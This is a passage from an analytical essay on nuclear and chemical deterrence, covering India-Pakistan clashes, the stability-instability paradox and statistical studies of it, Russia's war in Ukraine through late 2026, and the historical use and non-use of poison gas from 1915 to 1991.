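In 2019 and 2025, India sought a different kind of gain. It wanted to deter attacks in Kashmir by punishing Pakistan for them, and it struck deeper each time. In 2016 it had sent raiders across the Line of Control, as Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* notes. Yet the Pulwama bombing came less than three years after those raids, and the Pahalgam killings came six years after the 2019 strike on Balakot. The strikes may have prevented other attacks, but there are too few cases to show it.

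Leaders did better than their countries. Narendra Modi won re-election three months after Balakot, though he might have won anyway. Pakistan promoted its army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal ten days after the 2025 ceasefire, and according to The Wire, Pakistan's diplomatic role has grown substantially since then. Fearon set aside such private benefits in his model.

The day after the Pahalgam killings, India also suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides up the rivers Pakistan's farms depend on. India has rejected an arbitration order that set the suspension aside, according to Hindustan Times' *9 years of talks, 2 nations, one deal* (2026). Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) reports that India is still years away from being able to store or divert water on a large scale. But Pakistan has said it would treat any diversion as an act of war, so the dispute now includes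 something much more important to Pakistan than mountain posts.

Relations have stayed bad. In July 2026 Indian troops fought for about two hours with men trying to cross the line at Rajouri. The Russian outlet Vesti, citing India's NDTV, called it the first major breach of the ceasefire. In October Pakistan condemned what it called threats from India's defence minister and promised a forceful response to any attack (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan condemns Indian defence minister's remarks threatening military aggression* (2026)). A Pakistani minister visited Delhi for a regional forum in November, but India's position on the Indus Waters Treaty had not changed, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No change on Indus Waters Treaty stance’* (2026).

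### The stability–instability paradox

The usual explanation for such fighting is the stability–instability paradox, the claim that safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller wars between nuclear powers more likely. The American strategist Glenn Snyder worked out the logic in 1965.

If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither will deliberately start a nuclear war unless its survival is at stake. If one of them then seizes a few mountain posts, the victim can threaten nuclear retaliation, but both governments know that carrying out the threat would lead to the destruction of the victim's own cities. The threat therefore does nothing to protect the posts, and the attacker has only conventional forces to worry about. The more confident both sides are that nobody will start a nuclear war, the freer they are to fight over small things.

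Max Margulies and Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point argue that nuclear-armed states keep nuclear threats for their vital interests and fight over lesser ones with conventional weapons. This works as long as each side knows which interests the other considers vital. They apply this argument to the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan.

In the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, the paradox is a claim about q, the chance that attacking brings on the catastrophe. Suppose nuclear war would do the attacker 10,000 units of damage and staying at home carries no risk of it, so r = 0. A raid for a prize worth 10, with a 60 per cent chance of success and ordinary losses of 2, is worth 4 before counting the nuclear risk. An invasion for a prize worth 1,000, with the same chance of success and ordinary losses of 200, is worth 400. The raid is worthwhile if its chance of causing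 nuclear war is below 0.04 per cent, and the invasion if its chance is below 4 per cent. If the actual chances are 0.01 per cent for the raid and 20 per cent for the invasion, the same arsenal deters the invasion but not the raid.

The paradox requires a low q, and it also requires the risk to shrink faster than the prize, because nobody should accept much danger for a small prize. A raider must be able to tell a risk of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, and the experts in the Carnegie workshops were far less precise than that.

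Under the stability-instability paradox, the victim of a small attack can also fight back with less risk of nuclear war. Pakistan wasn't going to start a nuclear war to keep the posts at Kargil, so India could use its army to take them back. The paradox can explain why small attacks happen without implying that the attacker gains from them.

### Does fear keep the fighting small?

Others think nuclear deterrence worked in the same clashes. Arif argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons limited what India dared to do in 2025, and that Pakistan's pilots also held back, firing at Indian jets only from their own airspace. SIPRI also says that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Clary found no evidence that any crewed aircraft crossed into the other country's airspace, though he attributes this to respect for air defences. The armies exchanged no fire along the border south of Kashmir, and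 the navies stayed out of the fighting.

This is hard to reconcile with a q of zero. A government certain that the conflict could not go nuclear would have had less reason to keep its pilots on its own side of the line in 1999. The two views are largely compatible, since one explains why the clashes start and the other why they stop. They differ on what would happen if nuclear war became less likely, in which case the paradox predicts more small wars.

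The political scientist Paul Kapur predicts the opposite for South Asia. India has the stronger conventional forces, so he argues that Pakistan could risk provoking it at Kargil only because India feared that a full-scale invasion might end in nuclear war. In his view, a safer nuclear balance would have left Pakistan exposed to overwhelming retaliation. Nothing about Kargil rules out his argument, which explains better than the paradox does why the weaker country moved first.

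In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries. She concludes that both sides thought they could control escalation and saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first, and that this confidence led them to take greater risks with conventional weapons.

Some of that confidence looks misplaced. By Chauhan's account, India planned to manage escalation by making sure it delivered the final strike. If Pakistan had followed the same rule, neither side could have stopped. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. SIPRI warned in 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related bases, combined with disinformation, had risked turning the fighting into a nuclear crisis, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly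 sparked nuclear crisis*.

### What the statistics show

Political scientists have also looked for the paradox in data on all states. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states year by year over more than a century, allowing for other influences on conflict. War was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. He also found signs that nuclear weapons encouraged risk-taking in smaller disputes, as the paradox predicts.

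Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They pointed out that the earlier estimate made pairs of nuclear states some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Such an absurd number is typical of a known statistical problem that arises when one group in the data has no wars at all. The best-fitting estimate of that group's risk is zero, which implies an infinitely large effect, and the software stops at an arbitrary large value. Using methods they considered more suitable, they found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to have smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war.

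Whether two nuclear states have ever fought a war depends largely on whether the Kargil conflict counts as one. The usual definition requires at least a thousand battle deaths, and the official Indian and Pakistani counts add up to 980. The Correlates of War project, a standard source for studies of war, uses a higher figure for Pakistan's losses and counts Kargil as a war.

The most striking figures in favour of the paradox come from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a 2015 draft paper by Kroenig and Trager. They studied pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, and called a pair stable if each state could deliver warheads to the other's homeland. The data cover 624 pair-years (one pair observed for one year) and 46 militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. Disputes broke out in 10 per cent of the stable pair-years and 4 per cent of the unstable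 ones.

After adjusting for distance, military strength, democracy, trade and the time since the last dispute, Kroenig and Trager estimate that moving to nuclear stability is associated with a 950 per cent rise in the probability of a dispute, from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year for an average pair. That is about one extra dispute in 220 pair-years. The 95 per cent confidence intervals both start near zero, and extend to 0.4 per cent for unstable pairs and 3.4 per cent for stable ones. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, and the unadjusted gap, a factor of about two and a half, is a safer figure.

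Rivals who expect to clash may build missiles that can reach each other, which would produce the same pattern without the paradox. Kroenig and Trager tested for this by removing the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan, from the data, and the result held. When they allowed for how likely each pair was to become stable, the rise shrank to about 400 per cent.

Better methods can't do much about the shortage of cases. At most nine countries had nuclear weapons at any time in those years, which makes at most 36 pairs. Dozens of the pair-years come from a single relationship, the American–Soviet rivalry. Most of the other pairs, such as Britain and France, had little reason to fight with or without the bomb.

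Suppose that nuclear weapons had no effect on how often states fought, and that pairs like these went to war on average once in 500 pair-years. The chance of seeing no war in 624 pair-years would be about 29 per cent, so a record without war would be weak evidence that the weapons prevented it. If the pairs had instead gone to war once in 100 pair-years, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent, and the same record would be strong evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often these states would have fought without nuclear weapons, which nobody can observe. The 1950–1992 data also end before any of the three clashes described here.

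### When nuclear risk calls for more soldiers

In the paradox, nuclear war is something leaders choose. In Schram's 2025 model, nobody would choose it, but any conventional war could escalate into nuclear war by accident, as in brinkmanship. A challenger wants something that a defender holds. The defender decides how many conventional forces to commit, which determines its chance of winning, p (in the earlier condition, p was the attacker's chance). The challenger then decides whether to attack, and the defender whether to fight or give way.

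Schram assumes that evenly matched armies fight for longer, which leaves more time for an accident. In his equations, a war ends conventionally at a rate of α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant and p is one side's chance of winning, and turns nuclear at a rate of n. If α is 0.25 and n is 0.1, a war between evenly matched sides has about a 9 per cent chance of turning nuclear, compared with only 3.5 per cent if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

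Deterrence then requires two things. The challenger must expect to lose by fighting, and the defender must prefer fighting to giving way. Suppose the prize is worth v to each side, fighting costs each of them c per unit of time, and nuclear war would cost each of them N. The challenger holds back when

p ≥ αv/(c + nN),

and the defender is willing to fight when

p ≥ 1 − αv/(c + nN).

The defender needs enough forces to meet the higher of these limits. The table uses invented values of α = 0.25, c = 10 and N = 1,000.

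| Value of the prize (v) | Accident rate (n) | Defender's chance of winning that stops the challenger | Chance at which the defender will fight | Needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 17% | 83% | 83% |

When the prize is valuable, doubling the accident rate lets the defender manage with fewer soldiers, because it was always willing to fight and the extra danger frightens the challenger. When the prize is minor, the defender needs more soldiers. The challenger was already easy to frighten, but the defender would now rather give way than run the risk, so its threat to fight is believable only if more soldiers improve its chance of winning. More nuclear danger can therefore make a mountain post harder to protect, whereas according to the paradox, the problem is too little danger.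 In the model, wars become rarer as the accident rate rises, but partly because defenders sometimes give up the prize.

Schram's South Asian example is India's decision in August 2019 to end the special status of the part of Kashmir it governs. India sent 40,000 to 45,000 extra soldiers and police, bringing the total to about 100,000. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics in parliament whether they wanted him to go to war. Schram thinks India may have sent so many extra forces because of the nuclear risk, since overwhelming strength would make any fight short. That is possible, but India also needed them to enforce curfews on Kashmiris who opposed the change, and would probably have sent many of them even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons.

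The assumption that short wars are safer does not fit May 2025 well. The fighting at Kargil lasted more than two months, but India never struck Pakistan's side of the Line of Control. The 2025 clash lasted four days and included a strike about a mile from Pakistan's nuclear planners and perhaps an accidental hit on a nuclear site. Schram suggests that later models should allow for a heavy opening attack that raises the risk of escalation. If the risk comes mainly from what an army hits, a government that strikes harder to end a war quickly could cause the accident it is trying to avoid.

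## Russia's war in Ukraine, and conquest by a nuclear power

Ukraine, unlike India and Pakistan, had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and no ally had promised to fight for it. Russia could therefore attack without fearing that Ukraine would destroy it. But the governments that came to Ukraine's aid included the United States, Britain and France. Each could ruin Russia in a nuclear war, and be ruined itself, so Russia's safety depended on keeping those three countries out of the fighting.

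### The war in late 2026

Russia held about 118,000 square kilometres of Ukraine in July 2026, a fifth of the country, according to *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. It has taken about 75,000 of those since the 2022 invasion. Russia made most of its gains in the first five weeks, and Ukraine won back much of that land before the end of that year. Since then the front has moved very slowly. Russian troops needed almost two years to advance 50 kilometres and take the city of Pokrovsk, an average of about 70 metres a day.

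Ukraine's army chief says Russia took about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026, not the 6,500 it claims (Vivdych 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Sources disagree on whether Russia gained or lost territory in November. *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (ta3 2026) reports a Russian gain of under 20 square kilometres, based on an analysis by the news agency AFP, while *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко 2026) reports a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometres.

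CSIS estimates these losses from February 2022 to June 2026:

| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 400,000–450,000 | 125,000–150,000 |
| Killed, wounded or missing | 1.4 million | 525,000–625,000 |

Other counts differ. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026) cites a Western estimate of one million Russians killed and wounded by late February 2026. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of 1,658,374 Russian losses by 1 December, including a record 68,104 in November. The ministry does not say how many died, and it has reason to overstate Russian losses.

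CSIS also estimates that Russia lost nearly eight soldiers for every one Ukraine lost in the first half of 2026, up from two or three. I trust that ratio less than the totals.

CSIS put Ukrainian casualties at 500,000 to 600,000 in January and at 525,000 to 625,000 in July, so the ratio seems to rest on a difference of 25,000 between two estimates with ranges 100,000 wide. The finding that Russia was losing 30,000 to 34,000 soldiers a month and signing up about 27,000 is more reliable.

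The Russian economy has slowed without collapsing. It grew by 0.6 per cent in 2025. *Where does Russia stand after four years of full-scale war?*, from the Stockholm research centre SCEEUS, puts export earnings 13 per cent below their pre-war level.

Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. They agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, and on 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round before the new year (Xinhua, *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end*, 2026). American envoys were still working on a settlement in early December, when they met British, German and French officials (Meduza, *Witkoff and Kushner hold talks with the national security advisers*, 2026).

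President Vladimir Putin's terms help to explain the deadlock. In December 2025 he stood by his demand that Ukraine give up its hopes of joining NATO and leave four provinces entirely, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* (2025). A month later Ukraine still held roughly 22,000 square kilometres of those provinces. Russia's net gain in the year to July 2026 was about 2,900 square kilometres. At that pace its army would need more than seven years to take the rest of the four provinces, and at 30,000 casualties a month it would suffer over 2.5 million more.

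### What Russia has won and lost

*4 Years Later*, a February 2026 assessment of the war's gains and losses by Harvard's Russia Matters, lists several gains for Russia. Russia has seized most of Ukraine's coal, about 40 per cent of its metal resources and a great deal of good farmland. It has also made Ukrainian membership of NATO much less likely, since at least eight member governments now oppose it.

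The population of the occupied areas is harder to count, but one estimate puts it at 6.4 million before the invasion and about 3.5 million now. If that is right, one Russian soldier has died for roughly every eight people now living there, some of whom were under Russian control before 2022. Liberman found that an occupier can profit from an industrial society, but much of the population here has fled and much of the area is in ruins.

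Western governments have frozen $340 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, more than one and a half times Ukraine's annual output before the invasion. Russia may get some of that money back in a settlement, but its war dead are a permanent loss, and it won't undo the decision of Finland and Sweden to join NATO, which added 1,340 kilometres to the alliance's land border with Russia.

Some of the war's costs to Russia are smaller than they sound. By October 2025 nearly 40 per cent of its refining capacity had been offline at some point, mostly because of Ukrainian strikes, but Reuters put the fall in oil processing at 3 per cent. Russia's public debt is only about 20 per cent of its output. Still, for the country as a whole, it is very hard to find a value for the land high enough to cover the losses. In the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, the ordinary cost of fighting, c, probably already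 exceeds the value of the prize, even without a catastrophe.

### Why Putin may see it differently

Russia Matters doesn't calculate a net result, because nobody knows what value Putin puts on each item. According to CSIS, he sees Ukraine as part of Russia's historical empire, and a leader who thinks that way may set G far higher than an economist would.

He also suffers little from the war himself. His approval rating has stayed above 80 per cent since late 2022, though Russians may not answer pollsters frankly, because the state has brought political charges against more than 4,000 citizens since the war began. Real household incomes have risen by about 30 per cent since 2021. The state has expropriated more than 500 firms, which it can sell on to loyal businessmen.

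Putin also misjudged the war. Russian officers told their men to pack dress uniforms, and a few days into the invasion Putin told Pakistan's prime minister that it would be over in a few weeks. He may still be badly informed. The *Financial Times* reported that military briefings had given him a "rosy picture" of the war (Institute for the Study of War, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025*, 2025). The director of the CIA said much the same a year later (Lister, *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*, 2026).

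A leader with accurate reports might still keep fighting. Stopping would not bring back the soldiers he has already lost, so he only has to compare the next few months of war with the peace on offer. A peace that looked like defeat could cost him his office, and perhaps his freedom or his life.

### What the nuclear threats prevented

On the day of the invasion Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he put his nuclear forces on a special alert.

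NATO governments sent no combat troops and refused to close Ukraine's skies to Russian aircraft. President Joe Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. But he had already said in December 2021, before Putin made either threat, that he did not plan to send American troops. Russia's arsenal probably did more to deter NATO than Putin's speeches did, and many Americans would have opposed sending troops anyway.

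The condition can explain why Western governments would send Ukraine weapons but not soldiers. Suppose they valued a Ukrainian victory at 100 and counted a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000. If sending troops raised Ukraine's chance of winning by 70 percentage points and brought other losses of 20, it would be worth 50 before counting the nuclear risk. If sending weapons raised the chance by 30 points and brought other losses of 5, it would be worth 25. But if troops also raised the chance of nuclear war by 2 percentage points and weapons raised it by 0.1, the expected loss from nuclear war would be 200 for troops and 10 for weapons. Sending troops would then be worth −150 and sending weapons 15, so the governments would send only weapons.

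Fear of escalation also slowed weapons deliveries to Ukraine. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the refusal to send long-range ATACMS missiles partly by the need to avoid heading toward a third world war. Ukraine first fired ATACMS in October 2023, but Biden did not let it use them against targets inside Russia until November 2024. He agreed to let allies send F-16 fighters in May 2023, and the first arrived in August 2024. Pilot training took some of that time, and low stocks and cost delayed other weapons, so nobody can say how many months of delay the nuclear threats caused.

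Ukraine eventually received each of these weapons, and Russia did not attack NATO in return. Critics of Biden's caution conclude that he could have sent everything at once. His defenders can answer that the slow pace made each step tolerable to Moscow, and the record fits both views. Deterrence also restrained Russia, which attacked Western weapons once they were in Ukraine but, in the first years of the war, did not bomb the depots in Poland that supplied them.

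### How close nuclear use came in autumn 2022

In September 2022 Ukraine broke through the Russian lines near Kharkiv. Putin called up 300,000 reservists, said his nuclear warnings were "not a bluff", and declared four Ukrainian provinces part of Russia. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk that autumn that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons. Russia Matters, citing Burns among others, reports that Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons if Ukraine seemed about to push his army out, but it links the threat to Russia's retreat in spring 2022.

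Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) reports that the White House at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50 per cent. David Sanger of the *New York Times* gave a similar figure for a scenario in which Ukrainian forces shattered the Russian lines and looked able to retake Crimea. If that scenario had a one in five chance of happening, it contributed a risk of about 10 per cent, well below 50 per cent.

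American officials also said at the time they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons. In November Russia abandoned the city of Kherson without using any, six weeks after Putin had declared it Russian for ever. So losing annexed land was not enough to trigger a nuclear attack. Perhaps Putin never meant to carry one out, or perhaps private American warnings and the public disapproval of China and India changed his mind. Because the retreat from Kherson was orderly, he also never faced the collapse that worried Washington most.

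### Kursk, the new doctrine and the bombers

Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024 and soon held nearly 1,000 square kilometres. It was the first time foreign troops had occupied Russian land since the Second World War. Russia fought back with conventional forces and had recovered almost all of the territory by early 2026.

Putin changed Russia's published nuclear doctrine while Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk. Under the 2020 version, Russia could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons when the existence of the state was in jeopardy. The version he signed on 19 November 2024 requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which would cover an attack by Ukraine.

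That same day Ukraine fired American ATACMS missiles at a Russian arsenal in the Bryansk region. Russia replied two days later by firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It warned Washington about half an hour beforehand.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons, using drones hidden in trucks that its agents had driven close to several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia's doctrine provides for nuclear retaliation against attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. Losing about ten bombers hardly did that, since Russia kept its submarines and land-based missiles, but a nervous government could have read the raid as the start of a larger attack. Ukraine has since hit a factory that makes Russia's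 intercontinental missiles, according to Russia Matters.

Russia's nuclear threats were evidently believable when they were meant to keep NATO armies out of the war, but much less so when they were meant to prevent drone and missile strikes or the loss of a few hundred villages. Schelling's theory suggests that this was because each Ukrainian step raised the risk of nuclear war only a little, and Ukraine, already fighting for its existence, was willing to accept more risk than Russia could credibly impose.

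### What other governments have learned

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its soil. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and by 1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia. Moscow had held the launch codes, so to keep a usable arsenal Ukraine would have had to build its own controls and maintain the weapons while short of money and under pressure from Washington and Moscow. A working arsenal would very probably have deterred the invasion of 2022, but Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to stop Ukraine from getting one.

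Iran shows the danger of coming close to a nuclear weapon without having one. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the level used in bombs. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026, and CSIS lists American deaths in that war among its smaller totals, alongside those in Grenada and Panama. The attackers faced almost no risk of nuclear retaliation (q was close to zero) and believed that waiting would bring a nuclear-armed Iran, so they had the same preventive motive as Germany in 1914. A government may conclude from this that it needs the bomb, or that trying to get one is the most dangerous thing it could do.

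Israel's nuclear weapons also did not stop Iran from firing hundreds of missiles at it in 2024 and 2025. Iran could assume that Israel would not respond to conventional missiles with nuclear weapons.

Interest in nuclear weapons has grown, but less than the headlines suggest. The Asan Institute found in 2025 that 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own bomb. A Chicago Council survey had already found 71 per cent in December 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine, so the main cause of this support is probably North Korea. Officials and experts, who would have to make the decision, are more reluctant, and only about a third were in favour in a 2024 survey by the political scientist Victor Cha.

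Elsewhere, governments have mostly sought another country's protection. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should explore options related to nuclear weapons, and welcomed a French offer to discuss extending its deterrent to allies. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan that September. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said in 2024 that his country needed either nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then quickly added that it was not building a bomb. Such statements don't commit a government to building a weapon, and SIPRI still counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026. But weapons programmes take years and governments hide them, so the lack of new nuclear-armed states in the first few years after 2022 would be weak evidence of what governments have decided.

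### How far mutual ruin reaches

Russia has sent troops to seize land in Georgia and Ukraine, neither of them in NATO. It has taken none from Estonia or Latvia, which are in NATO, though both have large Russian-speaking minorities and armies far smaller than Ukraine's. These cases are too few to prove much, and Putin may simply want Ukraine more. Still, one would expect this pattern if the threat of mutual ruin protects the states that can inflict it and those they have promised to defend, but does very little to protect anyone else.

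The nuclear standoff can make things worse for a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Fear of nuclear war kept Russia from attacking Poland, but it also kept NATO's armies out of Ukraine, which improved Russia's chance of winning. The standoff also complicates peace. Russia broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, so Ukraine has good reason to doubt a new one and wants Western governments to guarantee any settlement. They would then be promising to risk a nuclear war, which they refused to do in 2022.

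Ukraine has nonetheless made conquest ruinous with mines, trenches and cheap drones, much as Bloch expected the rifle to do. That supports Mueller's view that a big war can be self-defeating without nuclear weapons. But Putin discovered how ruinous the war would be only after he attacked. Waltz thought the great advantage of nuclear weapons was that leaders could foresee the damage, and Ukraine had no way to show Putin in February 2022 how badly the next four years of war would damage his army.

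## Chemical weapons from 1915 to the present

Between the world wars, many people expected poison gas to make a major war too terrible to start. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the Allies and chemical warfare, describes how gas attacks from the air became a common theme of apocalyptic writing in the 1920s. Governments with large stocks of gas still went to war in 1939, but they hardly used it against each other.

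### Gas in the First World War

French troops used tear gas from August 1914, in amounts so small that the Germans never noticed, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). In January 1915 the Germans fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian lines, where the cold kept much of the gas from vaporising. They had more success on 22 April near Ypres, in Belgium, releasing chlorine from cylinders along about five miles of front. The Allied line broke, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. The wording of an 1899 declaration did not cover the cylinders, because it applied only to projectiles that spread poisonous gas.

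Planners hoped gas would break the stalemate cheaply. According to NDU Press (2020), Erich von Falkenhayn, head of the German general staff, wanted a weapon that would not overburden German industry, and the developer of a British gas launcher calculated that it could kill Germans for sixteen shillings each. The armies used about 125,000 tons of gas, according to *Trauma-toxicology*, a medical review. If gas killed about 91,000 soldiers, that is 1.4 tons per death, far more than sixteen shillings would have bought.

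Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* breaks the casualties down by country. The last column follows from its figures.

| Country | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 475,340 | 56,000 | 12% |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4.5% |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 4% |
| Austria-Hungary | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3% |
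| United States | 72,807 | 1,462 | 2% |
| Italy | 60,000 | 4,627 | 8% |
| Others | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The round numbers are plainly estimates, and the count leaves out men who died of gas poisoning after the war. Even so, gas caused only about 1 per cent of the ten million military deaths. Military Wiki attributes 4 per cent of combat deaths to gas, which would probably mean at least twice as many gas deaths as the usual count.

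Russia suffered more than 60 per cent of the gas deaths, and many of its soldiers had poor masks or none. Elsewhere soldiers improvised with wet cloths within days of Ypres and soon had proper masks. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, burned the skin, so masks alone did not protect against it. But it killed few of the men it injured. It also lingered on the ground, so an attacker could not easily occupy a position he had just gassed.

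Wind could blow gas back onto the side using it. At Loos in September 1915, British chlorine injured more than 2,000 British soldiers, though only a few died. Armies later reduced this small-scale blowback by delivering most of their gas by artillery and mortar, so that the cloud formed over the enemy, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* explains. In the German offensive on the Aisne in May 1918, gas made up 80 per cent of the shells in the long-range bombardment, according to History Hit's *10 Facts About Gas and Chemical Warfare in World War One*. The Germans advanced a long way towards Paris but lost the war within six months.

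Gas raised the attacker's chance of winning, p in the condition pG − c > (q − r)D, only until the enemy had masks and gas of its own. After that, gas raised the cost of fighting, c, for both armies without making either much more likely to win.

### Why the armies of the Second World War held back

Long-range bombers made gas seem far more dangerous because they could carry it to cities. Trefz thinks this did more than anything else to push the European powers towards a policy of not using gas first. But governments could reduce the danger by preparing for it. Britain had distributed about 38 million gas masks by the start of the war, and no government could distribute comparable protection against a hydrogen bomb. The two atomic bombs of 1945, though small by later standards, killed more people than gas did on all the battlefields of 1914 to 1918. The catastrophe D in a gas war was therefore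 modest compared with one in a nuclear war, and preparation made it smaller.

In the earlier example, attacking for a prize of 100 brings an expected gain of 40. If a gas war were certain to follow and would reduce that gain by 10, the attack would still be worth 30, so the enemy's gas wouldn't deter it. Now suppose the attacker is already at war and could raise its chance of winning by five percentage points by using gas first, for an expected gain of 5. If the enemy replied with gas, the attacker would gain nothing and lose 10. Using gas first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a reply is below one in three. Against an enemy with no gas, the attacker keeps the 5.

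That is roughly what happened. Britain, France and Germany all had gas in 1939 and still went to war. By Dorsey's account, as EuropeNow reports it, the Allies always meant to use gas only if the enemy did, and the Axis states presumably held back for fear of retaliation.

Fear was only one of Germany's reasons for not using gas. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready to fire when war began. Germany then gave gas a lower priority because of its early conventional victories and a growing shortage of raw materials. It had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which the Allies did not have, but it was deterred partly because a German chemist mistakenly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably knew about them.

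Leaders' personal dislike of gas is harder to weigh. Franklin Roosevelt detested it and promised publicly in 1943 that the United States would never use it first. Gas had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918, and writers often offer this as the reason he held back from using it in battle. He can't have had a general revulsion to gas, since his government used it to murder more than two million people, most of them Jews, in killing centres such as Treblinka and Auschwitz. The victims were prisoners with no masks and no army to retaliate for them.

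In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gassing Germany, and told them it was absurd to bring morality into it when everybody had used gas in the last war. The chiefs advised against it for almost entirely practical reasons. They expected that gas would not be decisive and that German retaliation would hurt Britain.

Fear of retaliation explains less well why Hitler did not use his nerve agents in 1945, when Germany was close to total defeat and he had little reason left to care about the consequences. By then Germany had few aircraft left to deliver them, and its transport was in ruins. Even if the threat of retaliation no longer frightened Hitler, it may still have frightened the officers and officials who would have had to carry out his orders, because they had families in cities the Allies could gas.

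### Victims who could not reply

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had gas to retaliate with, and *World War II air campaign* adds that neither had protective equipment. Iddon, in *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*, adds the example of Egypt, which used gas in Yemen in the 1960s. Japan did not use gas on any significant scale against American forces, whose government had threatened to retaliate.

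Iraq used gas on a larger scale in the war it started with Iran in 1980. From 1983 its army fired mustard gas, and later nerve agents, at Iranian infantry who outnumbered its own troops. Iran had little protection and almost no gas of its own. In March 1988 Iraq also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside its own borders, killing up to 5,000 people. In April it used gas heavily to retake the Faw peninsula, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer, partly because it feared gas attacks on its cities. *A review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard in Iranian veterans* notes that mustard gas is cheap and easy to use, and that complications can appear forty years after exposure.

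Iraq's use of gas is the clearest modern case of chemical weapons helping an army in battle, but it didn't make the war worthwhile. Iraq ended eight years of fighting with enormous losses, heavy debts and almost no new territory, because the war's toll (c) had been ruinous long before Iraq's gas became effective.

In 1991 Saddam Hussein still had chemical weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove his army out of Kuwait. The American secretary of state, James Baker, had warned Iraq's foreign minister that using them would bring vengeance, and Iraq understood this as a nuclear threat. Saddam had the same weapons as in 1988 but faced a much stronger enemy. Gas might have done him little good anyway, because coalition bombing had wrecked Iraqi communications and coalition troops moved quickly in protective suits.

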